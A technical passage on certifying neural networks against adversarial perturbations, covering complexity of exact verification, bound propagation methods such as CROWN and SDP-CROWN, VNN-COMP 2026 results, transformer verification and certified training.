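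Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every element of a list. Suppose the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The network has one input per set, all starting at 0, and a set counts as chosen once its input rises above 2/3. The output becomes positive when every element is in a chosen set. The smallest change that does this raises the inputs for {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the minimal ℓ1 distance is 4/3. With d sets the threshold is 1 − 1/d, and for large d the distance is almost exactly the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate that size to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of elements.

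The constant in this theorem depends on how neurons are counted. In the proof, n is the number of elements, and the construction uses neurons that take the maximum or minimum of many values. Building those from ReLUs takes more than n neurons, so counting every ReLU would make the factor smaller, though it would still grow logarithmically.

The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, and it concerns guarantees that hold for all networks. A fast method may still give good bounds on a particular network. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact ℓ∞ distance, Weng and colleagues' own fast lower bounds were within a factor of two or three of it.

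### Networks with few inputs

The constructions above use one input per variable or set, so they leave open whether verification is easy when there are few inputs. If it were, that would help with sets like the slanted digits in VNN-COMP 2026, where a few numbers determine the whole image.

Counting linear regions gives a useful bound on the running time only when the network has few inputs. Each hidden layer of n neurons can cut every existing region into at most about nᵈ pieces, where d is the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program in each. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where ℓ is the number of layers, including the output layer. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons,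 there are at most about 10,000 regions for two inputs and 10 billion for five. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the formula gives 10¹⁵⁶⁸, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns that 100 ReLUs can have.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent, so that adding inputs would multiply the running time by some factor without changing how fast it grows with n. Whether such an algorithm exists was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues proved that none does, under standard assumptions, even for networks with a single hidden layer. The exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Each further hidden layer also moves the problem at least one level up the W-hierarchy, a series of problem classes believed to be progressively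 harder.

Their proof encodes a large search in a few inputs. The search is for three linked nodes, one of each colour, in a graph whose nodes have three colours. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node, so with 1,000 nodes of each colour, three inputs can represent a billion possible trios. The output gains up to 1 for each input that matches a node's number and up to 1 for each pair of inputs that matches a link. It can reach 6 if a linked trio exists, and otherwise never exceeds 5. The nodes are numbered so that no two pairs have the same sum, which makes it possible to identify a link from the sum of two inputs. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, only 1 and 8 add up to 9.

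If the depth is unlimited, finding the exact distance is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. That input can encode several choices in its digits, so 352 can stand for the choices 3, 5 and 2. The early layers extract the digits, and later layers check whether those choices satisfy a formula.

Froese and colleagues also show that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that with two or more, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. If the constant were easy to compute, dividing the margin by it would give a quick certificate.

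### Unstable neurons and the cost of a query

In practice, the running time depends more on the number k of unstable neurons (those whose input can change sign within the ball) than on the total number of neurons. Unstable neurons create up to 2ᵏ cases. Checking all 2ᵏ at a million per second would take about one second for k = 20, 13 days for k = 40 and 37,000 years for k = 60. A good solver rules out most cases in groups, but its running time can approach these figures when its bounds are loose.

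More neurons become unstable as the radius grows. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights w and its input is z at the original image. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, its input ranges from z − ε‖w‖₁ to z + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The neuron is unstable if this range contains both negative and positive values, and doubling ε doubles its width.

In the two-input network from the first section, the number of cases to check grows with the radius. At (0.3, 0.1), its ReLUs receive 0.4 and 0.2, and each of these can change by up to 2ε within a radius of ε. Up to a radius of 0.1 both ReLUs stay on, so there is one case. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the second ReLU is unstable, which makes two cases, and beyond 0.2 both are unstable, which makes four. The true distance is 0.2, so a proof at half that distance has to check only one case, while a proof close to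 the full distance has to check two.

If the same share of neurons is unstable, doubling the width doubles k and squares the number of cases. The input dimension d matters because it affects ‖w‖₁. Designers usually scale initial weights in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps z about the same size whatever the number of inputs, but ‖w‖₁ still grows like √d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same radius a typical first-layer neuron with this scaling has a range seven times as wide. This doesn't apply to the first layer of a convolutional network, where each neuron sees only a small patch of the image. In deeper layers, each layer's ranges depend on those of the layer before. A verifier also has to use ranges it can prove, which are often wider than the real ones, and it must treat a neuron as unstable unless it can prove otherwise.

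The radius also affects how precise a proof has to be. Within radius ε of (0, 0), the small network's lowest score is 1 − 2ε. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two ReLUs and gives a lower bound of only 1 − 4ε. This bound is positive for any radius below 0.25, so one calculation proves robustness. At 0.5 or above, a single adversarial example disproves it. For radii in between, the network is robust but the interval bound can't prove it, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

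Large networks should behave similarly. At radii well below the true distance, loose bounds can be enough to prove robustness, and at radii well above it, there are usually many adversarial examples to find. Just below the true distance, the verifier needs nearly exact bounds, and just above it, the adversarial examples may occupy a tiny part of the ball. A test at one fixed radius is this difficult only for images whose distance is close to that radius, while a search for the exact distance is this difficult for every image.

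All of this requires the network to be piecewise linear. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) point out in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that networks with smooth activations lack this structure, and consider exact distances effectively infeasible to compute for such networks, which have no finite list of linear cases to check.

### Hard in general, but not always in practice

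Exact methods don't scale to large realistic networks. Papers on certification often infer this from NP-completeness, but it doesn't follow. *PROVEN* (Weng et al.), for instance, describes finding the largest certifiable radius as NP-complete and "thus" computationally infeasible for such networks. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness means that any fast algorithm must fail on some networks. Those networks may look nothing like trained ones, and the theorem gives no running time for any particular network.

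Logical formulas show how big the difference can be. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. But suppose its clauses amount to "X1 is true", "if X1 then X2", "if X2 then X3" and so on. The first clause fixes X1, which fixes X2, and after 100 steps the formula is solved without guessing. Similarly, fixing one ReLU in a verifier can narrow the ranges of others until they become stable too. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark, sat_relu, that encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues list it among the problems that tools attempted under the usual rule that a benchmark's time limits total at most six hours.

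Reluplex was already evidence against the simple argument from the number of activation patterns. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns. They still proved several properties, such as that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many ReLUs never had to be split into cases. But a single query could take hours even on these tiny networks, so the result shows only that the worst case is a poor predictor of actual running time.

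Cost also depends on how a network is written down. Take a neuron whose input z stays between 1 and 3 throughout the ball, so that it is always on. For every number z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Replacing z with the right-hand side doesn't change the network's function, so every minimal adversarial distance stays the same. But both new ReLUs are unstable, so making the same change to 50 stable neurons adds 100 unstable ReLUs. The two ReLUs in each pair are never on together, so at most 2⁵⁰ cases are possible, but a verifier that treats them separately may check more. Relusplitter, a tool behind another VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, makes networks harder to verify by splitting ReLUs without changing the function. Slow verification is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, since an equivalent network might be much easier to verify.

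None of this makes exact distances tractable for large networks. No theorem guarantees that trained networks are easy, and Bosman and colleagues' failed queries on CIFAR-10 suggest that many are not. The case against computing exact distances for large networks rests on results like these and on the growth in unstable neurons. The hardness theorems also imply that no general-purpose algorithm will make the computation tractable for all networks.

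### Ways around the barrier

One response is to accept a looser bound. An incomplete verifier can run in polynomial time without contradicting these theorems, but its lower bound is not guaranteed to be close to the true distance.

Another approach is to change the network. Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons, and some architectures keep the Lipschitz constant below a chosen value by design, which removes the need to compute it afterwards. Restricting the weights can also simplify a hard calculation. Froese and colleagues show that the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time if all weights after the first layer are non-negative. However, a restricted network may be less accurate.

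Randomized smoothing leaves the network unchanged and certifies a different classifier, which outputs the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The proof uses only the share of votes for each class, so it works for networks of any size, however many unstable neurons they have. The certificate applies to the majority-vote classifier, and the minimal adversarial distance of the original network remains unknown.

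## Proving lower bounds with bound propagation and case splitting

To certify a radius for an existing network, a verifier only has to show that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball. It does this by computing a lower bound that provably holds for every input there. If a fast calculation doesn't give a positive bound, the verifier can compute a tighter one or split the problem into cases.

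The two-input network from the first section shows what each step adds. The inputs to its two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so g = 1 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). The network's answer is A as long as g is positive, as it is at (0, 0), and the exact ℓ∞ distance from that point to an adversarial input is 0.5.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer from the input to the output. Suppose a neuron has weights w and constant b, and the ranges of its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r. The range of its weighted sum then has midpoint w·c + b and half-width |w|·r, where |w| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU replaces any negative end of this range with zero. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

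Within radius ε of (0, 0), z1 and z2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU outputs at most 2ε. This gives the lower limit of 1 − 4ε from the previous section, which certifies radii below 0.25. The limit is loose because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Both ReLUs could output 2ε only if x1 were 2ε, which is outside the ball. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

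Interval bounds are less limited than this suggests. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes theorems that extend the universal approximation property of networks to interval proofs. Roughly, for any given network, another network computes nearly the same function and can be verified with interval bounds. The known construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain, so it is not a practical method. But it shows that the looseness of interval bounds depends partly on how a network represents its function.

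### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

A tighter method encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The input z of such a ReLU ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u. The output y is zero from z = l to z = 0, then rises with slope 1 to the point (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above this graph and forms a triangle with it, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

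The top edge of the triangle gives the upper line, and any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line:

- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- y ≥ αz.

A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, because it equals either z or 0 throughout the ball.

CROWN, a method from 2018, uses these lines to work backwards from the output:

1. Compute a range for the input of every ReLU.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
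3. Replace each output with one of its lines. For a lower limit on the margin, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
4. Write each z in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the network's inputs remain.
6. Minimise the resulting linear function over the ball. The minimum is its value at the original input minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients.

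In the small network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both ReLUs have negative weights in g, so

g ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − x1 ≥ 1 − 3ε.

This certifies every radius below 1/3. The improvement over intervals comes from step 4, where x2 cancels because it raises z1 by as much as it lowers z2.

In a deeper network, the verifier must also prove the ranges in step 1. It can compute them with interval bounds, which is fast, or run the backward calculation separately for every hidden layer, which gives narrower ranges and therefore smaller triangles.

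Zonotopes also track dependencies between neurons, but they are propagated forward through the network. A zonotope represents each value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns e1, e2, ..., each between −1 and 1. With x1 = εe1 and x2 = εe2, the sum z1 + z2 is 2εe1, so e2 cancels here as well. Each unstable ReLU adds a new unknown for its error. On the small network, the result is again 1 − 3ε. Intervals and zonotopes both come from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs. Singh (2025) surveys its use on neural networks.

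### Optimising the slopes

The small network needs only upper lines, so α plays no part in it. It matters when a ReLU has a positive weight. Take the score

0.2 + ReLU(z) − z/2, with z between −1 and 1,

which can arise when a value reaches the output both through a ReLU and around it. Since ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, the true minimum is 0.2, at z = 0.

CROWN uses a rule of thumb that sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here, α = 0 gives 0.2 − z/2, which falls to −0.3 at z = 1, and α = 1 gives 0.2 + z/2, which falls to −0.3 at z = −1, so both proofs fail. With α = 0.5, the z terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.2.

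α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It treats the lower limit as a function of all the slopes and adjusts them to raise it, much as training adjusts weights to reduce a loss. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop at any point and still have a proof. The slopes also affect the ranges of the hidden neurons, and the verifier can optimise those ranges together with the final limit.

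### Splitting into cases

If the limit is still negative, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one for each of the ReLU's states. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, sets aside any whose limit is positive, and splits the others again. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when it has proved every case or found a real adversarial example.

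For the small network at radius 0.4, three cases are enough.

| Case | Lower limit on g | At ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No split | 1 − 3ε | −0.2 |
| h1 off | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 |
| h1 on | 1 − 3ε | −0.2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 |

With h1 off, the relaxation of h2 alone is tight enough, so the verifier does not split h2. With h1 on, it must also split h2. All three final cases have the limit 1 − 2ε, so full splitting certifies every radius below 0.5, the true distance.

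A split also constrains z to be at least 0 in the "on" case and at most 0 in the "off" case. Backward substitution doesn't use this constraint, because its last step minimises over the whole ball. For example, suppose the score is again 0.2 + ReLU(z) − z/2, where z = x1 + x2 and both inputs are between −0.5 and 0.5. In the "on" case, the score is 0.2 + z/2, and its minimum over the ball is −0.3, at (−0.5, −0.5). But z is −1 at that point, so the point is outside the "on" case.

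β-CROWN brings the fact back in with a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. In the "on" case, βz is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the score:

0.2 + z/2 ≥ 0.2 + z/2 − βz.

The right-hand side is a linear function that the verifier can minimise over the whole ball as before. With β = 0 the minimum is −0.3. With β = 0.5 the z terms cancel and the minimum is 0.2, which is the exact answer. Each split neuron gets its own multiplier, and gradient ascent tunes the multipliers along with the slopes. A badly tuned multiplier loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the best multipliers give the exact minimum for each case, so the method is complete given enough time.

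This approach suits graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once with the same matrix operations, whereas a mixed-integer solver typically solves a separate linear program for each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later refinement to α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines all of these steps. The refinement removes parts of the input set that have already been verified, so that later cases cover less. On one type of control problem, this cut both the problem size and the running time by over half.

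The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant at VNN-COMP 2026, suggest how much splitting adds. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns no answer if all three are inconclusive. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks that Reluplex tested in 2017, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved. On the small sentence classifiers of safeNLP, it proved 161 of 418. The remaining proofs needed a further technique, usually splitting.

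### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Without splitting, better lines can't raise the small network's lower bound above 1/3. At the point (ε, 0), both ReLUs receive ε and output ε, so their sum is 2ε. Each neuron's triangle also allows an output of 1.5ε there, for a sum of 3ε. The triangle is already the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU, and the ranges of z1 and z2 are exact, so no other convex relaxation of the individual neurons can rule out the sum of 3ε.

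In 2019, Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they called the "convex relaxation barrier". Given the same ranges for the neurons, a method that relaxes each ReLU separately can't do better than the linear program that uses all the triangles. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), Chiu, Chen and colleagues describe the lines of bound propagation as essentially optimal in this sense for ℓ∞ balls. This explains why bound propagation does well in ℓ∞, but it also means that improving the slopes alone will eventually stop helping.

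Considering two neurons together gets past the barrier. The sum ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is always the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these exceeds 2ε in the ball. Adding the constraint

h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε

to the triangles removes the false point and gives g ≥ 1 − 2ε. The verifier then certifies every radius below 0.5 without splitting anything. Multi-neuron relaxations derive constraints like this for small groups of neurons. They have to choose the groups carefully, because a layer of 1,000 unstable neurons has almost 500,000 pairs.

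Such a constraint is also a cutting plane, an inequality that every real output satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, with a multiplier for each one that works like β. BICCOS finds them during the search. Suppose a verifier has proved that no adversarial example has both ReLU 1 and ReLU 2 on, and let a1 and a2 be 1 when the respective ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Then any adversarial example must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1, and the verifier can use this inequality in every other case. α,β-CROWN includes both methods.

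Lagrangian methods break verification into small problems linked by multipliers, but they usually treat each neuron independently. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* uses zonotopes to keep some of the dependence between neurons in these small problems.

### Euclidean balls

Relaxing neurons separately loosens the bounds much more in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. In an ℓ∞ ball, every input can change by the full radius at once, so treating the inputs as independent loses no precision at the first step. In an ℓ2 ball, a large change to one input leaves less room for the others to change. Standard bound propagation does not account for this when choosing its lines, because it first encloses the ball in a box. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, where n is the number of inputs.

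The identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 shows where the loss arises. When z ranges over an interval centered at zero, the upper line keeps z/2 and replaces |z|/2 with its maximum. Suppose the inputs of n ReLUs lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around zero. Each |z| can reach ρ, so the separate maxima of |z|/2 add up to nρ/2. But the sum of all the |z| in the ball is at most √n·ρ, so the true maximum of the summed |z|/2 terms is only √n·ρ/2. For 10,000 ReLUs, the separate maxima add up to 5,000ρ, while the true maximum is 50ρ.

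Semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, can take account of this coupling, but it needs an n × n matrix for each layer and its running time grows with the cube of n. Chiu and colleagues consider it impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN applies the semidefinite approach only to the constant term of each linear bound. For a ball around zero, output weights c and any slopes s, the resulting bound is

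c·ReLU(x) ≥ s·x − ρ‖φ‖₂, where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ, 0).

With every cᵢ = −1 and every sᵢ = −1/2, each φᵢ is −1/2 and the last term is √n·ρ/2, as above. For balls centred elsewhere, the formula has one extra number per layer, which the verifier tunes as it does the slopes.

In the small network, z1 and z2 lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius √2·ε. The box-based relaxation gives g ≥ 1 − (1 + √2)ε and certifies radii up to about 0.414. SDP-CROWN gives g ≥ 1 − 2ε, which certifies radii up to the true ℓ2 distance of 0.5 without splitting.

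The difference is large on real networks too. Chiu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with nine layers, 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images in ℓ2, β-CROWN 5% and BICCOS 6%, taking up to 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% in 73 seconds per image. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, the method that gave Szegedy and colleagues an almost worthless bound for AlexNet, certified 47.5% in almost no time. Case splitting was slow on this network and certified far fewer images than this much cruder method, because the bounds it started from were too loose. The Lipschitz bound is therefore worth trying first for an ℓ2 certificate, and a verifier's record in ℓ∞ is poor evidence that it will do well in ℓ2.

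### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Results from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, show what these methods can verify. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in 2026. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What can vary | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
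| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 values | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 values | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 values | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

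The first row shows clear progress. When Katz and colleagues first studied these collision-avoidance networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every property on VGG16 but left 28 open on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. In the easiest VGG16 properties, only one pixel changes. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, each of which takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, so a single pixel affects at most 576 of them. The others keep fixed values and need no relaxation. Neurons in later layers depend on larger patches, but far fewer neurons become unstable than if the whole image had changed. The hardest properties change the whole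 image, but Ladner and colleagues don't state by how much. The result therefore shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, with an average limit of 20 minutes per property, but it doesn't establish a useful certified radius. Similarly, the image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200. Their ResNets, which are networks with connections that skip layers, have 17 or 19 convolutional layers. With a limit of 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 properties on CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 on TinyImageNet. These figures are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed the benchmarks, selected the images. It drew them at random and then removed those that plain CROWN could certify, which makes the benchmarks harder than the full test sets. It kept some images with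 known adversarial examples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch tools that wrongly report proofs.

The networks were easier to verify than ordinary ones because their developers had used CROWN's bounds in training. The 2026 report refers to the 2022 competition for details of both benchmarks and doesn't repeat the radius, so readers can't tell from the counts alone how large the certified distances are.

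The stated ℓ∞ radius for the two vision transformers is 1/255, or one grey level. The networks are very small, with two and three layers and three attention heads each, and they classify only 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to bound and trained the networks mainly on PGD examples. For one network, they also added a small penalty based on interval bounds. The designers removed images that PGD could attack successfully within 1,000 restarts and images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 properties.

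Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the filtering had removed nearly every image that could have produced one. A program that always answered "holds" would have had the same score. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers, and one of α,β-CROWN's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The figure of 123 is therefore much better supported than the 200. The proofs counted in the competition are generally claims that nobody refuted, and one entrant, SobolBox, describes its own "holds" answers as unsound.

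Vibecheck came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also a co-author of the competition report, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines the methods above, including zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slopes and case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,108 properties in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. It settled slightly more properties than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet (178) and fewer on the vision transformers (111). This suggests that AI tools can now quickly reproduce years of work on verifiers, although Vibecheck doesn't extend the range of networks that anyone can verify.

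### Memory

For larger networks, the calculation may not fit in memory. To bound every neuron in one layer in terms of an earlier layer, backward substitution needs a table with a row for each neuron in the later layer and a column for each neuron in the earlier one. If both layers have 65,536 neurons, the table has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest graphics processor at VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 gigabytes. Verifiers save memory by skipping stable neurons. They can also save memory in convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the input, but not in fully connected layers.

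Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations require these tables to be on a single processor. They divide the tables among several processors by adapting two techniques from the training of large models. This removes one practical limit on network size but does not tighten the bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything about a larger network.

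### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks because of attention, the step that updates each word or image patch using information from the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x · x between −1 and 1, even though a square is never negative. The products then pass through softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1.

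*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tightens its bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they don't prove that the first is the largest. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The method also keeps the products as exact quadratic expressions instead of enclosing them between lines. On a small model, the share of cases in which it proved attention stable was on average 28 percentage points higher than with CROWN.

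These techniques have proved a limited property of GPT-2. The method checks whether one attention head in the first layer keeps giving the most weight to the same word when every value in the word embeddings changes slightly. Earlier research had identified two heads that detect repeated words, and the paper tests them on 60 newly written sentences that each repeat a name. With changes of up to 0.0005, the method proved that one head was stable in every sentence and the other in only one. At 0.001 the first head was still stable in 95% of the sentences, but at 0.002 it failed as well. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so none of these proofs covers replacing one word with another.

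Beyond the first layer, the method relies on the sampled error estimate, so its next-word results are not certificates. It also becomes less precise as models get larger. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), it confirmed 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

An exact radius is easy to compute if the change occurs late enough in the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) considers a change to the last internal vector of a simplified transformer, just before the model turns it into a score for each possible next token. That step is linear, so the ℓ∞ distance follows from the formula for linear classifiers. It is the smallest value, over all rival tokens t, of

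(score of y − score of t) / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

where y is the predicted token and u_y and u_t are the weights that produce the two scores. If the prediction leads by 6 and the weights differ by 200 in total, the distance to that rival is 0.03. The calculation works for a model of any size, because it leaves out all the earlier layers. For the same reason, it gives no lower bound on the distance in terms of the model's input.

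*ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) works towards a zonotope method for large GPT models. The GPT-2 results show that a model's size means little in such work without the property, the radius and the layer where the perturbation is applied.

The networks with good certificates are still far smaller than those in use. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer from 2020, has 86 million parameters, over 1,100 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP. Current language models have billions or more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that abstract interpretation so far applies only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That is plausible for properties that involve few inputs or a single layer. For changes to a whole image or text,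 more memory and faster processors won't be enough without tighter bounds or networks that are easier to bound.

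## Training a network so that its distance can be bounded

Adversarial training can make a network robust without making its robustness possible to certify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using PGD adversarial examples. Under strong attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network classified 72% of test images correctly. But a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten images.

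Many networks fit the same training images, and provable bounds are much tighter on some than on others. Researchers can therefore change the network instead of the verifier. For ℓ∞, they usually add provable bounds to the training loss and still have to run a verifier afterwards. For ℓ2, they usually build the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, so the margin directly gives a certificate.

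### Training on interval bounds

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's lead over the other class. Interval training replaces m with the lowest lead that interval bounds allow anywhere within the radius, so the interval loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss there. Suppose the lead is 2 on the original image but its interval bound is −1. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the interval loss is 1.31, so interval training keeps adjusting the weights to raise that bound.

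Changing the weights of the two-input network from the first section can tighten its bounds. The network's distance at (0, 0) is 0.5, but interval bounds certify only radii below 0.25. If we replace the network with g = 1 − 2·ReLU(x1), the distance at (0, 0) is still 0.5, and the interval bound is 1 − 2ε, which certifies every radius below 0.5. But the new network's output doesn't depend on x2, and it classifies (0, 1) as A, where the original classified it as B. If B is the correct label, the new weights improve the certificate at (0, 0) but introduce an error at (0, 1).

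On real images, the drop in accuracy is large. With ordinary training, Mao and colleagues' seven-layer network classifies 91% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With interval training at 2/255, it classifies 67% correctly and the verifier certifies 56%. At 8/255, the figures are 49% and 35%.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds should give a more accurate training signal. One reason is that a tiny change in the weights can make a tighter bound jump. For example, CROWN's rule for the slope of a ReLU's lower line switches abruptly between 0 and 1. In a network whose score is ReLU(z), if z ranges from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the score is 0. If a training step raises the upper end to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to −1, although the true minimum and the interval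 bound both stay at 0. Gradient descent handles such jumps badly because a gradient describes only gradual changes.

Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the problem to such discontinuities and to a loss that is less smooth and more sensitive to the weights. Another difference, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, is that training on intervals changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter, while training on other relaxations does not have this effect.

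The evidence that looser bounds are better for training is mixed, however. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN calculation for the output. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, CROWN-IBP certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than plain interval training at a radius of 8/255 (32.6% versus 35.3%), but slightly more at 2/255 (57.1% versus 56.0%). It also certified more on TinyImageNet (22.1% versus 19.8%). Tighter bounds can therefore help, at least at small radii, but relaxing the interval loss has produced larger gains.

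### Mixing attacks with bounds

PGD estimates the worst-case loss from below, and interval bounds estimate it from above. MTL-IBP, a 2024 method by De Palma and colleagues, combines the two:

loss = (1 − τ) · PGD loss + τ · interval loss.

The weight τ sets the trade-off between the network's accuracy and how easy it is to certify. Other methods combine attacks and interval bounds differently. SABR runs PGD, then computes interval bounds only over a small box around the adversarial example it finds. TAPS uses interval bounds for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, so that the bounds' overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

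A mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a verifier computes them after training.

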